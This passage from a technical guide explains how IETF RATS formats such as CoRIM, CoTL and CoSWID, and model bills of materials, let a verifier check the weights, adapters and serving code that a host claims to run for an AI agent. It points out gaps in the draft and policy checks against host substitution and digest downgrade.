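The payroll agent's verifier would receive tags from the chip maker, the model developer, the agent builder and others, at different times. A concise tag list, or CoTL, lists the ones it should use. The working group once called it CoBOM, after "bill of materials". Wei Pan, who also co-wrote the draft, complained in the IETF's meeting chat (2023) that the name was hard to understand.

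A CoTL has its own identity, a validity period and a list of tags. If the verifier lacks any of the listed tags, it rejects the entire list. For example, the agent builder might move to a new base model with a matching adapter and issue a CoTL that names the new tags for both. A verifier that has received only the base model's tag will not activate it, so it cannot start accepting the new model until it also has the tag describing the expected adapter.

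The verifier owner decides whether to require CoTLs. Without that requirement, the verifier treats every tag as active as soon as it accepts the CoRIM. The owner may also need a policy for handling lists from several authorities. A CoTL does not pair particular versions with each other, so if an older list that includes the previous adapter is still in force, the verifier could accept the new base model with the old adapter. The builder can reduce that risk by giving its lists short validity periods.

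If the developer mistypes a digest, it can reissue the tag with the same identifier and a higher tag version. Versions normally start at 0, and a higher number means that the description has changed but the module has not. Alternatively, the developer can issue a tag with a new identifier and a "replaces" link to the old tag, and verifiers must then disregard the old tag. A tag with a "supplements" link adds information to the original, which stays in force.

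An auditor could use a replacement tag to withdraw its approval of flawed serving code, though an operator could still withhold the replacement. The verifier's limits on who may make statements about each part must also cover "replaces" links. Otherwise, a network card maker could cancel a statement about model weights.

### Profiles

The base format does not specify many details, such as what a raw value means or how a particular chip names its environments. A profile specifies them for one kind of attester. It can require or forbid optional fields, limit the permitted values, or add new fields and data types at the format's extension points. It must not change the meaning of anything in the base format. At a minimum, it has to explain how a CoRIM represents the keys for checking evidence and how those keys relate to the attesting environment.

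A profile's identifier is a URI or a registered number (an OID), and any change to the profile requires a new identifier. A verifier that does not recognise the identifier must reject the whole CoRIM, including any parts it could have understood. This rule prevents the verifier from misinterpreting a CoRIM by ignoring fields it does not know. For example, if a profile added a field that marks a digest as forbidden, a verifier that skipped the field would treat the forbidden build as approved.

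Under this rule, if a developer defined a profile for an AI model's weights and put everything into one CoRIM, today's verifiers would reject even the ordinary file digests. The developer could instead issue two CoRIMs, one with plain digests and no profile, and another for the statements that need new fields.

The existing hardware profiles give an idea of what a profile for AI would have to contain:

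- **Arm PSA** covers small connected devices, and Birkholz and colleagues cite it as their example of a profile. It identifies a chip design by its implementation ID and describes each firmware component by its digest and the key that signed it. It also connects the identity of each device to the public key that verifies its evidence, and it has a field for a security certificate's number.
- **Arm CCA**, which the IETF draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* covers, deals with confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. It separates the platform from the realm. The platform part resembles PSA, with an added value for the platform's configuration. The realm part covers the initial measurement of the virtual machine, further measurements that software can extend while the machine runs, and a value that the realm's owner can choose.
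- **AMD SEV-SNP** defines where to put the fields of the report that an AMD processor signs. They include the measurement of the virtual machine at launch, the firmware's version levels and a guest policy whose bits control matters such as debugging.

All three profiles start from a report whose layout the chip maker has fixed, so each profile mostly maps the report's fields to places in CoMID. None has a field for weights, a tokenizer or a system prompt. Someone writing a profile for AI would first need an agreed list of what the serving machine measures.

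### Status and reviews

The draft has existed since at least July 2022, when the IETF's *CoRIM* (2022) still had "Content missing" in place of the section on the container. The RATS working group adopted it that September. The minutes in the IETF's *RATS Agenda* show that in July 2025 a chair wanted outstanding comments dealt with before last call, the working group's final round of review. Last call began on 27 October 2025, and the draft was still in it more than a year later.

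Michael Richardson, who is shepherding Birkholz and colleagues' draft through the IETF, said in August 2025, "It's needed. It's well designed. It's long." Richardson also found it complex and tedious, and noted that nearly all its implementers were also its authors. There is therefore less evidence that other people could build compatible software from the text alone. Richardson thought another implementation would help, although the IETF does not require one at this stage.

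Two outside reviewers then read revision 9. Salz (2025), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, rated it ready apart from small points, but wanted a very careful copy-edit. Salz asked why the draft described a verifier's internal data and suggested moving everything about appraisal to a second document. Salz also wrote "I'm skeptical" about the conclusion that the standard is needed, but acknowledged a lack of familiarity with the field.

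The operations review was less favourable. In *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-corim-09*, Fioccola (2026) rated the draft "Has issues", mainly because it had no section on how organisations would deploy and manage CoRIM or handle older versions. Fioccola also asked for a guide to the document's structure and an earlier explanation of how verifiers use a CoRIM, and raised the idea of moving part of the text to a separate draft. The responsible area director had requested a security review at the same time, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

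Revision 12 meets some of these requests. Its introduction explains how the document fits together and introduces CoMID and CoTL. An early section outlines what the verifier does and addresses Salz's question by stating that the description should make verifiers behave consistently. The draft still has no section on operations. The working group had set a March 2026 milestone for splitting the draft to make it more readable, but revision 12 is a single document.

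The draft by Birkholz and colleagues has also kept growing, from 116 pages in revision 7 (March 2025) to 147 in revision 11 (July 2026) and more than 160 in revision 12. Some of the small errors that Salz had in mind are still there. For instance, the text lists manifest-creator as the only role for an entity in the CoRIM map, but the formal definition just below it also includes manifest-signer.

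The missing advice on older versions already matters in practice, because a verifier built for revision 11 expects COSE_Sign1 and has no rule for reading the multiple-signature form, even if it could check one of the signatures inside. Companies are implementing the specification before the text is final. At the November 2025 meeting, a participant from AMD told the IETF working group that active implementations depended on the specification becoming stable. A model developer that publishes CoRIMs now would be safest using a single signature and plain digests, and should expect to reissue the CoRIMs if the format changes again.

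## Describing a model release file by file with CoSWID

An open-weight model reaches its users as a folder of files. The developer usually splits the weights into numbered files called shards, and adds a tokenizer, a configuration file and a chat template. The developer could record the digest of each file as a separate measurement in a CoMID, or put all the digests in a CoSWID tag, which describes a software product and its files, and have the CoMID refer to that tag.

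Unlike CoRIM, CoSWID is a finished standard, specified in RFC 9393, *Concise Software Identification Tags* (Birkholz, Fitzgerald-McKay et al., 2023). It is a CBOR version of SWID, an XML format that companies use to inventory installed software and look up known vulnerabilities. In early experiments, the CBOR tags were 50 to 85 percent smaller than the XML ones. A SWID tag can hold a file's hash but cannot name the hash algorithm. CoSWID tags can name it, which makes them more useful for attestation.

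### What a tag contains

Every tag needs an identifier, a tag version, a software name and at least one entity (an organisation with a stated role). Most tags also need a software version. The documentation in NSA's *CoSWID Tag* describes most of the other fields as optional, so a valid tag may list no files.

The identifier must be globally unique. It can be a UUID, or a domain name followed by a slash and some text. The tag version works as it does in CoMID.

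One entity must have the role of tag creator. The tag should also name the software creator if the tag creator knows who that is. An auditor who hashes a release that its developer never signed would be the tag creator and would list the developer as the software creator. The other roles are aggregator, distributor, licensor and maintainer.

The payload lists directories and files. Each file entry must have a name and can also have a size in bytes, a path, a version and one hash. CoMID allows several hashes. Directories have no hash field, so a tag has no single hash for the whole release. An optional "key" flag marks files that the software needs to work.

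A payload may list more files than a machine has installed, because users can leave out optional parts. If the payroll company's host deleted the developer's chat template and used its own, the missing file alone would not contradict the tag. The company's appraisal policy would have to specify which files must be present, and the company could use the "key" flags to help choose them.

Links connect a tag to other tags or to documents elsewhere. Each link gives an address and a relationship, such as "requires" or "patches", and can refer to another tag by that tag's identifier.

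There are four kinds of tag:

- A **primary** tag describes installed software.
- A **corpus** tag describes software before installation, such as an installer.
- A **patch** tag describes a change to installed software and must link to the software it changes.
- A **supplemental** tag adds information to someone else's tag without altering it. An auditor could use one to add notes to a developer's file list.

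### A tag for an open-weight release

The tag below describes an invented model with 70 billion parameters. The names, sizes and digests are made up, but the layout is common among models on Hugging Face, a popular download site for open weights. The 1 at the start of each hash stands for SHA-256.

```
505(<<{
  / tag-id / 0: "models.example/example-70b-instruct-1.0",
  / tag-version / 12: 0,
  / software-name / 1: "Example 70B Instruct",
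  / software-version / 13: "1.0",
  / entity / 2: {
    / entity-name / 31: "Example Models",
    / role: tag creator and software creator / 33: [1, 2] },
  / payload / 6: {
    / directory / 16: {
      / fs-name / 24: "example-70b-instruct",
      / path-elements / 26: { / file / 17: [
        { / key / 22: true,
          / fs-name / 24: "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
          / size / 20: 4671000576,
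          / hash / 7: [1, h'5b1e...'] },
        / 29 more shards /
        { 24: "model.safetensors.index.json",
          20: 59630, 7: [1, h'c07a...'] },
        { 24: "config.json",
          20: 870, 7: [1, h'18d4...'] },
        { 24: "generation_config.json",
          20: 190, 7: [1, h'77f0...'] },
        { 24: "tokenizer.json",
          20: 11420000, 7: [1, h'a2c9...'] },
        { 24: "tokenizer_config.json",
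          20: 7300, 7: [1, h'0be3...'] },
        { 24: "chat_template.jinja",
          20: 4610, 7: [1, h'e95d...'] }
      ] } } }
}>>)
```

The tag lists all 36 files in about 3 KB and describes 140 GB of weights. The index file records which shard holds each part of the network. The configuration file gives the network's dimensions, and the generation file holds the default generation settings.

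Separate entries show which file doesn't match. If the host edits the chat template, only one of the 36 digests differs, and the company can see that the weights are still the developer's. Many older releases keep the template inside the tokenizer's settings file, so an edited template would look the same as a changed tokenizer setting.

### Linking the tag to an environment

The tag describes files without saying where a verifier should expect to find them. The CoMID-CoSWID linking triple supplies this. It names a target environment and lists the identifiers of one or more CoSWID tags that contain the environment's expected measurements:

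```
/ coswid-triples / 6: [
  [ { / class / 0: {
        / vendor / 1: "models.example",
        / model / 2: "example-70b-instruct" } },
    [ "models.example/example-70b-instruct-1.0" ] ]
]
```

The CoRIM draft (Birkholz et al.) requires the verifier to resolve such references, so the verifier needs the CoSWID tag too. The two tags can come from different parties. For example, the payroll agent's builder could sign a CoMID that names the environment and refers to a file list that the model's developer signed, without copying out 36 digests.

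The triple refers to the tag by identifier, with no digest or tag version. If the developer corrects its list and keeps the identifier, the builder's CoMID automatically refers to the corrected list. But the CoMID would also refer to a false tag if an attacker got the verifier to accept one under that identifier. The verifier therefore needs a rule about who may issue tags for this model, as well as its rule about who may issue the CoMID.

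A working verifier would also need instructions for processing the linking triple, which the draft does not give. Its section on transforming inputs has pseudocode for turning reference values triples and most other kinds into the verifier's internal records, but none for this one. A CoMID measurement has a key and a set of values, while a CoSWID file entry has a path, a name and a hash. A profile would have to state how to convert the file entry into a measurement, for example by using the file's path as the measurement key. It would also have to specify whether a match counts under the authority of whoever signed the file list or whoever signed the link.

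The formal definition of the triple also appears to contain a mistake. It uses "tag-id" from RFC 9393 as the type of the identifier, but the RFC defines that name as the field number 0. Software that enforced the definition literally would accept only zeros where the identifiers belong. The prose makes the intended meaning clear, but a developer who wants its list to work with unfamiliar verifiers has reason to prefer ordinary reference values, which every CoRIM verifier must support.

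### Where a model strains the format

| What the developer wants to record | Closest CoSWID field | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| File names, sizes and digests | Payload | Good |
| Who made and distributed the release | Entities | Good |
| Model name and version | Software name and version | Adequate; some models have no version number |
| Correction to a chat template | Patch tag | Good in principle |
| Separate adapter | Own primary tag with a "requires" link | Adequate |
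| Fine-tuned or compressed weights | New primary tag | Adequate, but the origin is unclear |
| Architecture and number format | None | Missing |
| Parent model | "Ancestor" link | Poor |
| Training data | None | Missing |

RFC 9393 uses "software component" for a release of software, a patch or an installation bundle. Model weights fit this term only loosely, because they are data that other software reads. This does not affect digest matching, because a shard is hashed the same way as a program. CoSWID also assumes that a tag is added when software is installed and removed when it is uninstalled. This fits weights less well, because a host may stream them from shared storage straight into GPU memory and never have the model folder on its own disk.

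In RFC 9393, a patch modifies software's files without changing its version, which distinguishes it from an upgrade. A fine-tuner who rewrote every shard but kept the version number could therefore label the result a patch, even though the model might now behave quite differently. Giving the fine-tuned model a new primary tag with a new name would be clearer. A separate adapter is not a patch, since it leaves the base model's files unchanged, but its tag can have a "requires" link to the base model.

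The patch tag is better suited to small repairs, such as a corrected chat template. But the original tag still lists the old template's digest, so if a linking triple named both tags, the verifier would have two expected values for one file and would need a rule that the patch takes precedence. The developer could avoid this by releasing the corrected version as 1.0.1 with a new primary tag.

The configuration file normally states some of the missing information, such as the architecture and the number format (16-bit, for example). The tag includes that file's digest, but a verifier that has only the digest cannot read these settings. The payroll company could read the file and approve this release, but it could not have the verifier apply a general policy such as "reject weights below 16 bits" to releases nobody has looked at.

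In RFC 9393, an "ancestor" link points to an earlier version on an upgrade path, and a "parent" link points to the bundle that a component belongs to. Neither is defined to record a base model. The format lets developers register a new relationship for this, such as "fine-tuned from", or agree on extra fields. It also lets anyone add named values made of text or integers.

Adding fields would not make all this information checkable. The attester can hash its weights, but it cannot measure what data they were trained on. A statement about training data or a parent model has to come from someone who witnessed the training or examined the records. In RATS terms, the statement belongs in an endorsement, and evidence from the running machine cannot confirm it.

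### Formats made for models

Three other formats were made for AI models or have parts for them. Two are bills of materials, which list a product's components and their origins, and the third is a signature format for model files.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has had an AI profile since version 3.0. The version 3.0.1 specification (SPDX, 2024) treats a model as a kind of software package, stretching the term as CoSWID does. A model's entry must give its name, version, supplier, release time, download location and purpose. The profile's own conformance rules concern only licences. Optional fields cover the type of model, its limitations, test metrics, energy use and the hyperparameters used to build it. A separate profile describes datasets, including how they were collected and their known biases.

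Hashes are optional in SPDX, so a complete and valid entry may contain nothing that a verifier could compare with evidence. Much of the rest is free text, which is hard for a program to compare. For example, the single text field *informationAboutTraining* is meant to cover training data, algorithms, fine-tuning and evaluation.

SPDX 3.1 may improve on this. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first release candidate updates the AI and dataset profiles, and that use cases for agentic AI are planned for the second. SPDX's *News & Announcements* page had not listed a final release by mid-October 2026. The same page announced Pitloom, a tool that extracts metadata from model files, including those in the safetensors format used in the example above, and writes SPDX documents. A document generated this way should at least match whatever information is recorded in the files.

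CycloneDX, a rival format whose version 1.7 is also Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), fills several of CoSWID's gaps. It has a component type for machine learning models. A sample in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a text-to-speech model with fields for its task, architecture family, specific architecture and training dataset, and lists the parent model among its ancestors. Other CycloneDX properties can mark a component as a tokenizer.

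The sample gives the parent's name and version and links to two more documents, but it does not include a hash of the parent. CycloneDX allows component hashes but does not require them. A reader can see which base model the developer says it used, but cannot tell exactly which files.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) comes from the Open Source Security Foundation and records much less about a model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of every file in a release and its hash. The list can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. Signers can use a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. The format has a place for annotations, but support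 for them was still planned in June 2025. OpenSSF was then working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

The signed statement in the software package *model-signing 1.1.1* is a list of file paths and their digests. This list is close to a CoSWID payload, and a short program could convert one into the other. The developer would have to sign the CoSWID version separately, because the existing signature covers only the OMS list.

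| Format | Digests | Architecture | Parent model | Training data | Can a verifier match it to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSWID | Optional, one per file | No field | No suitable field | No field | Yes, if the tag includes hashes and a profile explains how to use them |
| SPDX 3.0.1 AI profile | Optional | Free text | Free text or a relationship | Free text or a linked dataset | Only the hashes, after conversion |
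| CycloneDX 1.7 | Optional | Dedicated fields | List of ancestors | Linked dataset | Only the hashes, after conversion |
| OMS | Every file | No field | No field | Can hash dataset files | Yes, after conversion |

A standard CoRIM verifier does not read the other three formats, so "after conversion" means that someone has copied the hashes into a CoRIM. Whoever signs that CoRIM becomes the reference value provider. If the payroll company's host did the conversion, the verifier would be relying on the host for the developer's digests, unless the verifier also checked the original signature.

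Conversion also works only if both sides hashed the same thing. A bill of materials might give one hash for a compressed archive of the whole release, while the serving machine hashes 30 shards separately. None of the hashes would match, even if all of them were correct. OMS and CoSWID are less prone to this problem because both list individual files.

An operator could also run the OMS check inside the TEE and have the serving code refuse to load any model that fails. The verifier would then need only the digest of that code and assurance about which signers the code accepts. This avoids conversion but moves the whole comparison into software that the company must trust.

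### Pointing to a bill of materials

A developer that already publishes an SPDX or CycloneDX document does not need to repeat its contents in a CoRIM. The developer can publish the file digests as reference values and point to the document for the rest.

The CoRIM field for this, dependent-rims, is only advisory. If a verifier fetches a document and the entry includes a digest, the CoRIM draft by Birkholz and colleagues requires the verifier to check the document against the digest and not use it if the check fails. Without a digest, whoever controls the web server can replace the document at any time without invalidating the developer's signature on the CoRIM.

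The field also belongs to the CoRIM as a whole and doesn't identify a linked document's format or the environment it describes. In a CoRIM that covers a base model and an adapter, a reader would have to open a linked document to find out which one it describes.

A CoSWID link, by contrast, belongs to the tag for one release and can state the linked document's media type, but it has no field for a digest. Instead, the developer can put the bill of materials in the release folder and list it in the payload, where it gets a hash like any other file. The tag then fixes the exact text of the document, including any claims about training data.

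Evidence can also contain such a pointer, and the EAT profile for AI agents by Messous and colleagues has a claim for one. The attester signs that claim, so an operator who controls what the attester reports could choose a flattering document. A pointer in the developer's CoRIM is harder for the operator to alter.

Suppose the payroll company wants to know whether the model it uses was trained on leaked personnel files. The evidence contains a digest for each shard, and these digests match those in the developer's CoSWID tag. The tag also records the digest of a CycloneDX document that lists the training datasets. If that document also lists the shard digests, the company knows that the document applies to the weights on the server. If it gives only a model name, the developer may have written it for an earlier release and forgotten to update it, and the company could not tell this from the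 matching digests.

Even with an intact chain, the company has only the developer's word about the training data. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a consumer first decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the consumer can trust that signer less in future. But someone has to discover that the claim is false, which is much harder for a list of training data than for a list of files that anyone can download and hash.

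## How a verifier matches evidence against a CoRIM

When the payroll agent asks for records, the company's verifier may already hold CoRIMs from a chip maker, a model developer, a host and an auditor. It then receives evidence from the server and must work out which published statements apply. In the CoRIM draft, Birkholz and colleagues describe a reference verifier that does this in four phases and passes its results to the appraisal policy. They recommend but do not require this procedure, and a verifier can store its data in any form.

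| Phase | What the verifier does | Authority behind the new claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validation | Checks the inputs and converts them to a common form | None; it adds no claims yet |
| 2. Evidence | Loads the evidence into the appraisal claims set | Attester |
| 3. Corroboration | Compares reference values with the evidence | Reference value provider |
| 4. Endorsement | Adds endorsements whose conditions hold | Endorser |
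| Later phases | Runs further checks and applies the policy | Verifier or verifier owner |

The appraisal claims set (ACS) is the verifier's working record of what each party has claimed about one attester. A verifier appraising several attesters at once keeps a separate ACS for each.

### Checking and converting the inputs

The verifier first discards any CoRIM that has expired, has been revoked by an authorised source, or has a signature that does not lead back to a trust anchor. If a CoRIM has several signatures, the verifier must check at least the creator's, and the verifier's policy can require it to check others. It then extracts the tags and drops malformed ones. If the verifier's owner requires tag lists, it also drops every tag that no valid list has activated. After collecting its inputs, the verifier accepts no more until the appraisal ends, so a revocation that arrives during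 an appraisal takes effect only in the next one.

A verifier that discards a CoRIM continues the appraisal without it. For example, if the model developer's CoRIM expires on Friday night and the server reports the same weights on Saturday, the verifier will have nothing to compare them with.

The rules for evidence are stricter. The verifier must not process evidence that fails validation, which is usually a signature check. Unsigned evidence is acceptable only if the protocol that delivers it provides the necessary security.

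Each chip maker has its own layout for evidence, so the verifier also has to convert the report into CoRIM's environments and measurements. Birkholz and colleagues leave the conversion method to profiles and other documents. Their worked example uses a conversion that Arm's PSA profile defines. An AI workload also needs a conversion, which has to give each environment the same name as the CoRIMs do.

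### Environment-claim tuples

After conversion, the verifier handles every claim as part of an environment-claim tuple, a record that states what the claim is about and who made it. The evidence for the host's serving software might become this tuple, with the digest shortened:

```
{
  environment: { class: { vendor: "hosting.example",
                          model: "inference-server" } },
  element-list: [
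    { element-id: "server-image",
      element-claims: {
        version: "4.2.1",
        digests: [["sha-256", h'41b7...']] } } ],
  authority: [ the key that signed the evidence ],
  cmtype: evidence
}
```

The element list holds the measured elements and their values. The `cmtype` field records whether the tuple came from evidence, reference values or endorsements. A tuple can also name the profile that governs how to interpret it. Tuples with a similar layout hold cryptographic keys, the membership of larger units, and trust dependencies.

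A claim's name consists of its environment, element and type of value. The version and digest of the server image are therefore separate claims, although one tuple contains both. If two tuples have the same environment, type, authority and profile, the verifier merges their element lists. It keeps reports from different signing keys separate, even if they describe the same environment.

Every tuple in the ACS must have an authority because different parties can make contradictory claims about the same attester, as the IETF noted in an October 2024 version of the draft. Suppose the payroll company's host swaps in a cheaper model and signs a CoRIM that lists that model's digest as acceptable. The evidence will match that CoRIM. If the ACS recorded only that the weights had been confirmed, the cheaper model would look the same as the one in the contract. Because the ACS also records that the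 confirmation came from the host, the company can set a policy that requires confirmation from the developer.

The verifier records an authority as key material, such as a digest of the signer's certificate, and compares it byte by byte. The company's policy therefore needs an up-to-date list of which keys belong to which organisations. If the developer replaces its certificate, a rule that names the old one will stop matching.

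### The match-and-augment loop

The verifier starts the ACS with the converted evidence. It puts the converted reference values and endorsements in a staging area, where each record pairs a condition with the claims to add if the condition holds. It then works through the records, a process that the draft's authors call "match and augment":

```
ACS = claims from the evidence

for each record in the staging area:
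    if the record's condition matches the ACS:
        if adding its claims would break a rule:
            abort the appraisal
        add its claims to the ACS

return ACS
```

For a reference value, the condition is the expected environment and its measurements. The verifier compares this condition only with tuples from evidence. After a match, it adds the matching claims to the ACS again under the provider's authority. The added claims use the values from the evidence because a reference value may be a range, and the ACS must hold the one value the attester reported.

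Endorsements can depend on anything already in the ACS, including confirmed evidence and earlier endorsements. An endorsed values triple applies if its environment matches. A conditional endorsement also specifies measurements, and it applies only if all its conditions hold. The payroll agent's builder could use one to cover the combinations of parts it has tested. If the weights, adapter and serving code all have the listed digests, the verifier adds a claim that the builder tested them together.

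The order of the records matters because the loop visits each one only once. Suppose an auditor's endorsement depends on a claim that the builder's endorsement adds. If the verifier tried the auditor's record first, it would find no match and never return to it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the verifier to process a condition after any record that could affect it. The verifier can sort the records in advance or process some of them again.

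The instruction to abort is new in revision 12, where an addition that fails a consistency check ends the whole appraisal. In revision 11, Birkholz and colleagues had the verifier skip the failed addition. The checks apply to records about keys, which must contain at least one key that passes verification, and to records about how the parts of a machine fit together, which must not form a circle. Ordinary reference values and endorsements have no such check, so they cannot end the appraisal this way. A network card maker that lists only a revoked key for its card could therefore halt the appraisal of the entire payroll server, even if the other suppliers' statements are valid.

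### The rules for a match

In most comparisons, for a condition C to match an entry A in the ACS, A must contain everything that C specifies, with values that satisfy C. For most types of value, this means exact equality. The verifier ignores anything in A that C does not mention.

Every environment attribute in the condition must also appear in the evidence with identical bytes. A condition that gives a class but no instance can match any machine of that class, so a host can describe a thousand identical servers with one record.

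The draft is less clear about attributes inside the class. Suppose the evidence gives a vendor, a model and a layer, while the condition gives only the vendor and model. One sentence in revision 12 requires each attribute of the environment to be binary identical, which would make the two classes different. The draft's next paragraph restates the rule in terms of nested attributes, which suggests that the extra layer does not matter. A provider can avoid the ambiguity by using exactly the class attributes that appear in the evidence.

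Every element in a condition's list must have a counterpart in the evidence with the same identifier, and each value in the condition must match. These counterparts must all be in the same ACS entry. If one key signed the report on the serving code and another signed the report on its settings, a reference record that lists both the code and the settings would match neither report.

This is why two approved builds of one element need separate records: no file could match both digests at once.

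**Digests.** A condition and an entry can each list digests from several algorithms. Let H_C and H_A be the sets of algorithms in the condition and the entry, and let C(h) and A(h) be their digests for algorithm h. They match if

H_C ∩ H_A ≠ ∅, and C(h) = A(h) for every h in H_C ∩ H_A

They need at least one algorithm in common, and every algorithm they share must agree. The comparison also fails if either side is malformed or gives two values for one algorithm. For example, if a reference value lists SHA-256 digest x and SHA-512 digest y:

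| Digests in the evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| SHA-256: x | Match |
| SHA-256: x; SHA-512: y | Match |
| SHA-256: x; SHA-512: z | No match, because a shared algorithm disagrees |
| SHA-384: w | No match, because they share no algorithm |
| SHA-256: x; SHA-256: v | No match, because one algorithm has two values |

Requiring the digests to match for every shared algorithm prevents some downgrade attacks, in which an attacker gets the verifier to rely on a weak algorithm. Suppose a provider publishes a SHA-256 digest and a digest from an older, broken algorithm, and an attacker makes a malicious file with the same older digest. If the attester reports both digests, the SHA-256 values differ and the match fails. If it reports only the older digest, the malicious file passes, so a provider should leave out any algorithm it would not trust on its own.

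Algorithm names can also cause trouble, because SHA-256 can appear as the text "sha-256" or as the number 1. A verifier that does not recognise these as the same algorithm might skip the SHA-256 comparison and rely on a weaker digest that both sides list. Birkholz and colleagues recommend the number, but their worked example uses the text.

Version strings in the evidence must equal those in the CoRIM, since most numbering schemes do not define which version is newer. A missing flag does not count as false, so a condition requiring debug mode to be off will fail if the evidence doesn't mention debug mode. Security version numbers, masked raw values, ranges and integrity registers have more flexible rules.

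A profile can add its own comparison rules. The IETF's *Intel profile* (2025), for instance, supports set membership, masked values and numeric ranges. If a verifier cannot compare a value, it must treat the condition as unmatched.

### The draft's example

Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small device from an invented manufacturer, Acme Inc., using Arm's PSA profile. The verifier has a CoRIM from Acme and another from an invented certification company, Certifier Inc.

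Acme's CoRIM contains two reference values for the device's trusted firmware, named "PRoT". One gives the digest 9a27…86aa and the other gives a3fe…5065. Both have the same environment, which is an implementation ID that identifies the device's design, and both give the same key for the firmware's signer. The certifier's CoRIM contains a conditional endorsement that a device of that design holds security certificate 1234567890123 - 12345 if it runs the firmware with digest 9a27…86aa.

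The device sends signed evidence with its design, an identifier for the individual device and the digest 9a27…86aa. The verifier checks the signature, converts the evidence and loads it into the ACS. It then processes the three records:

1. Acme's record for 9a27…86aa matches. The evidence also identifies the individual device, but Acme's record does not mention that, so the verifier ignores it. It adds the firmware claims again under Acme's authority.
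2. Acme's record for a3fe…5065 describes the same environment but a different digest. The verifier adds nothing.
3. The certifier's condition matches, so the verifier adds the certificate number under the certifier's authority.

The ACS ends up with three entries:

| Type | Claim | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The firmware has digest 9a27…86aa | Device's public key, MFkw…Lg== |
| Reference value | The firmware has digest 9a27…86aa | Acme's certificate, 482e…78b3 |
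| Endorsement | The device has certificate 1234567890123 - 12345 | Certifier's certificate, 768f…75b1 |

If the device had reported a3fe…5065, the verifier would have Acme's confirmation but not the certificate. With any other digest, it would have only the device's own claim.

The certifier's condition can match the evidence directly, so the verifier would add the certificate even if Acme's CoRIM had expired. This is reasonable because the certifier evaluated that exact firmware. But another endorser might want its statement to apply only after the manufacturer has confirmed the digest.

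CoMID's authorized-by field is meant for this, but revision 12 does not fully support it. The pseudocode that converts a conditional endorsement copies the element's identifier and values but leaves out authorized-by. A verifier that followed it literally would drop the restriction and accept the attester's own claim. The pseudocode for a conditional endorsement series, in which only the first matching item applies, does copy authorized-by. The draft also contains an editors' note to check where authority comparisons apply. Until this is resolved, an endorser that depends on someone else's confirmation should check how the verifier handles the field.

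### Only policy can refuse an unknown component

In the example, one of Acme's two reference values failed to match on a healthy device. This is normal, because reference values describe alternative states and a device can be in only one at a time. If every failed match caused a rejection, no manufacturer could approve two versions of its firmware.

It also means that the loop doesn't reject evidence for failing to match a reference value. If an intruder replaces the payroll agent's serving code, the new digest won't match any reference value, so the verifier adds no confirmation. But the server's own claim stays in the ACS and the loop finishes normally, as it would if the verifier had no CoRIMs at all.

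The decision comes in the later phases, which Birkholz and colleagues leave outside the draft. Typically, the verifier passes the ACS to a policy engine, a program that applies the verifier owner's rules. The policy can add conclusions under the owner's authority, such as "this server runs approved software". The verifier then puts the claims that matter to the relying party into an attestation result.

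The payroll company's policy could work like this:

```
for each part the company requires:
    if the party responsible for it has not confirmed it:
        refuse

for each element in the evidence:
    if no party trusted for that element has confirmed it:
        refuse

accept
```

The check on required parts catches replaced serving code. It also catches a server that leaves its chat template out of the evidence, since the verifier can't confirm a digest that the server never reported. But it would miss an extra tool that sends email, because the company never listed that tool as required. The check on reported elements is meant to catch such additions.

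Both checks have to account for who confirmed each part, because the loop alone does not stop a network card maker from confirming model weights.

The policy must also check each copy of a component. Suppose the server has eight GPUs of the same class, each with its own serial number, and the GPU maker publishes one firmware digest for the class. The reference value matches if even one GPU has that firmware, and the confirmation identifies only the class, as in the Acme example. A policy that only looked for confirmed GPU firmware would therefore accept the server even if the other seven GPUs ran something else. The policy has to compare the digest in each GPU's evidence with the confirmed one.

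### Elements the reference does not mention

The verifier ignores extra elements, which is useful for ordinary software. A manufacturer can describe the firmware it knows without listing everything else on the machine, and an attester can report more detail without invalidating older reference values.

For an AI service, a reference value can match evidence that contains an important extra element. Suppose the host reports its model files and an adapter in the same environment, and the developer's reference value lists only the model files. The reference value still matches, although the adapter could change the agent's behaviour. The company's check on reported elements should catch this, because nobody has confirmed the adapter.

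Whether the adapter enters the ACS depends on what the verifier copies after a match, and revision 11 was unclear about this. Under the rule for processing reference values, the verifier copies the element list of the matched evidence, which includes the adapter. But in the worked example, the verifier copies "the matched element" from the reference value, which would leave the adapter out. The Acme device has only one element, so both instructions produce the same ACS for it.

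Revision 12 keeps both wordings. A further note on converting reference values refers to copying "the matched claims" from the evidence, which also suggests a narrower copy. The consequences for the payroll company are quite different:

| What the verifier copies | Claims under the developer's authority | Check on reported elements |
|---|---|---|
| The whole element list | Model files and adapter | Passes |
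| Only the matched elements | Model files | Refuses the adapter |

If the verifier copies the whole list, the ACS attributes to the developer a statement about an adapter the developer has never seen. The host could get the same apparent approval for any element it added to the environment. Two verifiers could each follow a passage in the draft and reach opposite results from the same inputs, even though the draft describes the reference verifier specifically to avoid such differences.

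A verifier that copies only the matched elements may still copy too much. An element can have several values, and the verifier ignores any that are not in the reference value when matching. The host could report the developer's correct digest along with a made-up version name. If the developer's reference value contains only the digest, a verifier that copies the complete element would also record the made-up name under the developer's authority.

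Copying from the reference value would avoid these additions but would fail for ranges. The safest approach is to copy values from the evidence, but only for the elements and fields that appear in the reference value. Revision 12 does not clearly require this.

A developer can limit the problem by listing every field it expects the evidence to contain, such as the name and version as well as the digest. An incorrect name would then prevent the match. The developer cannot list every adapter that a host might add, so the company needs to find out what its verifier copies. If the verifier copies whole element lists, the company's policy should compare the evidence with a fixed list of permitted elements instead of relying on the confirmations in the ACS.

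## How model and agent measurements get into evidence

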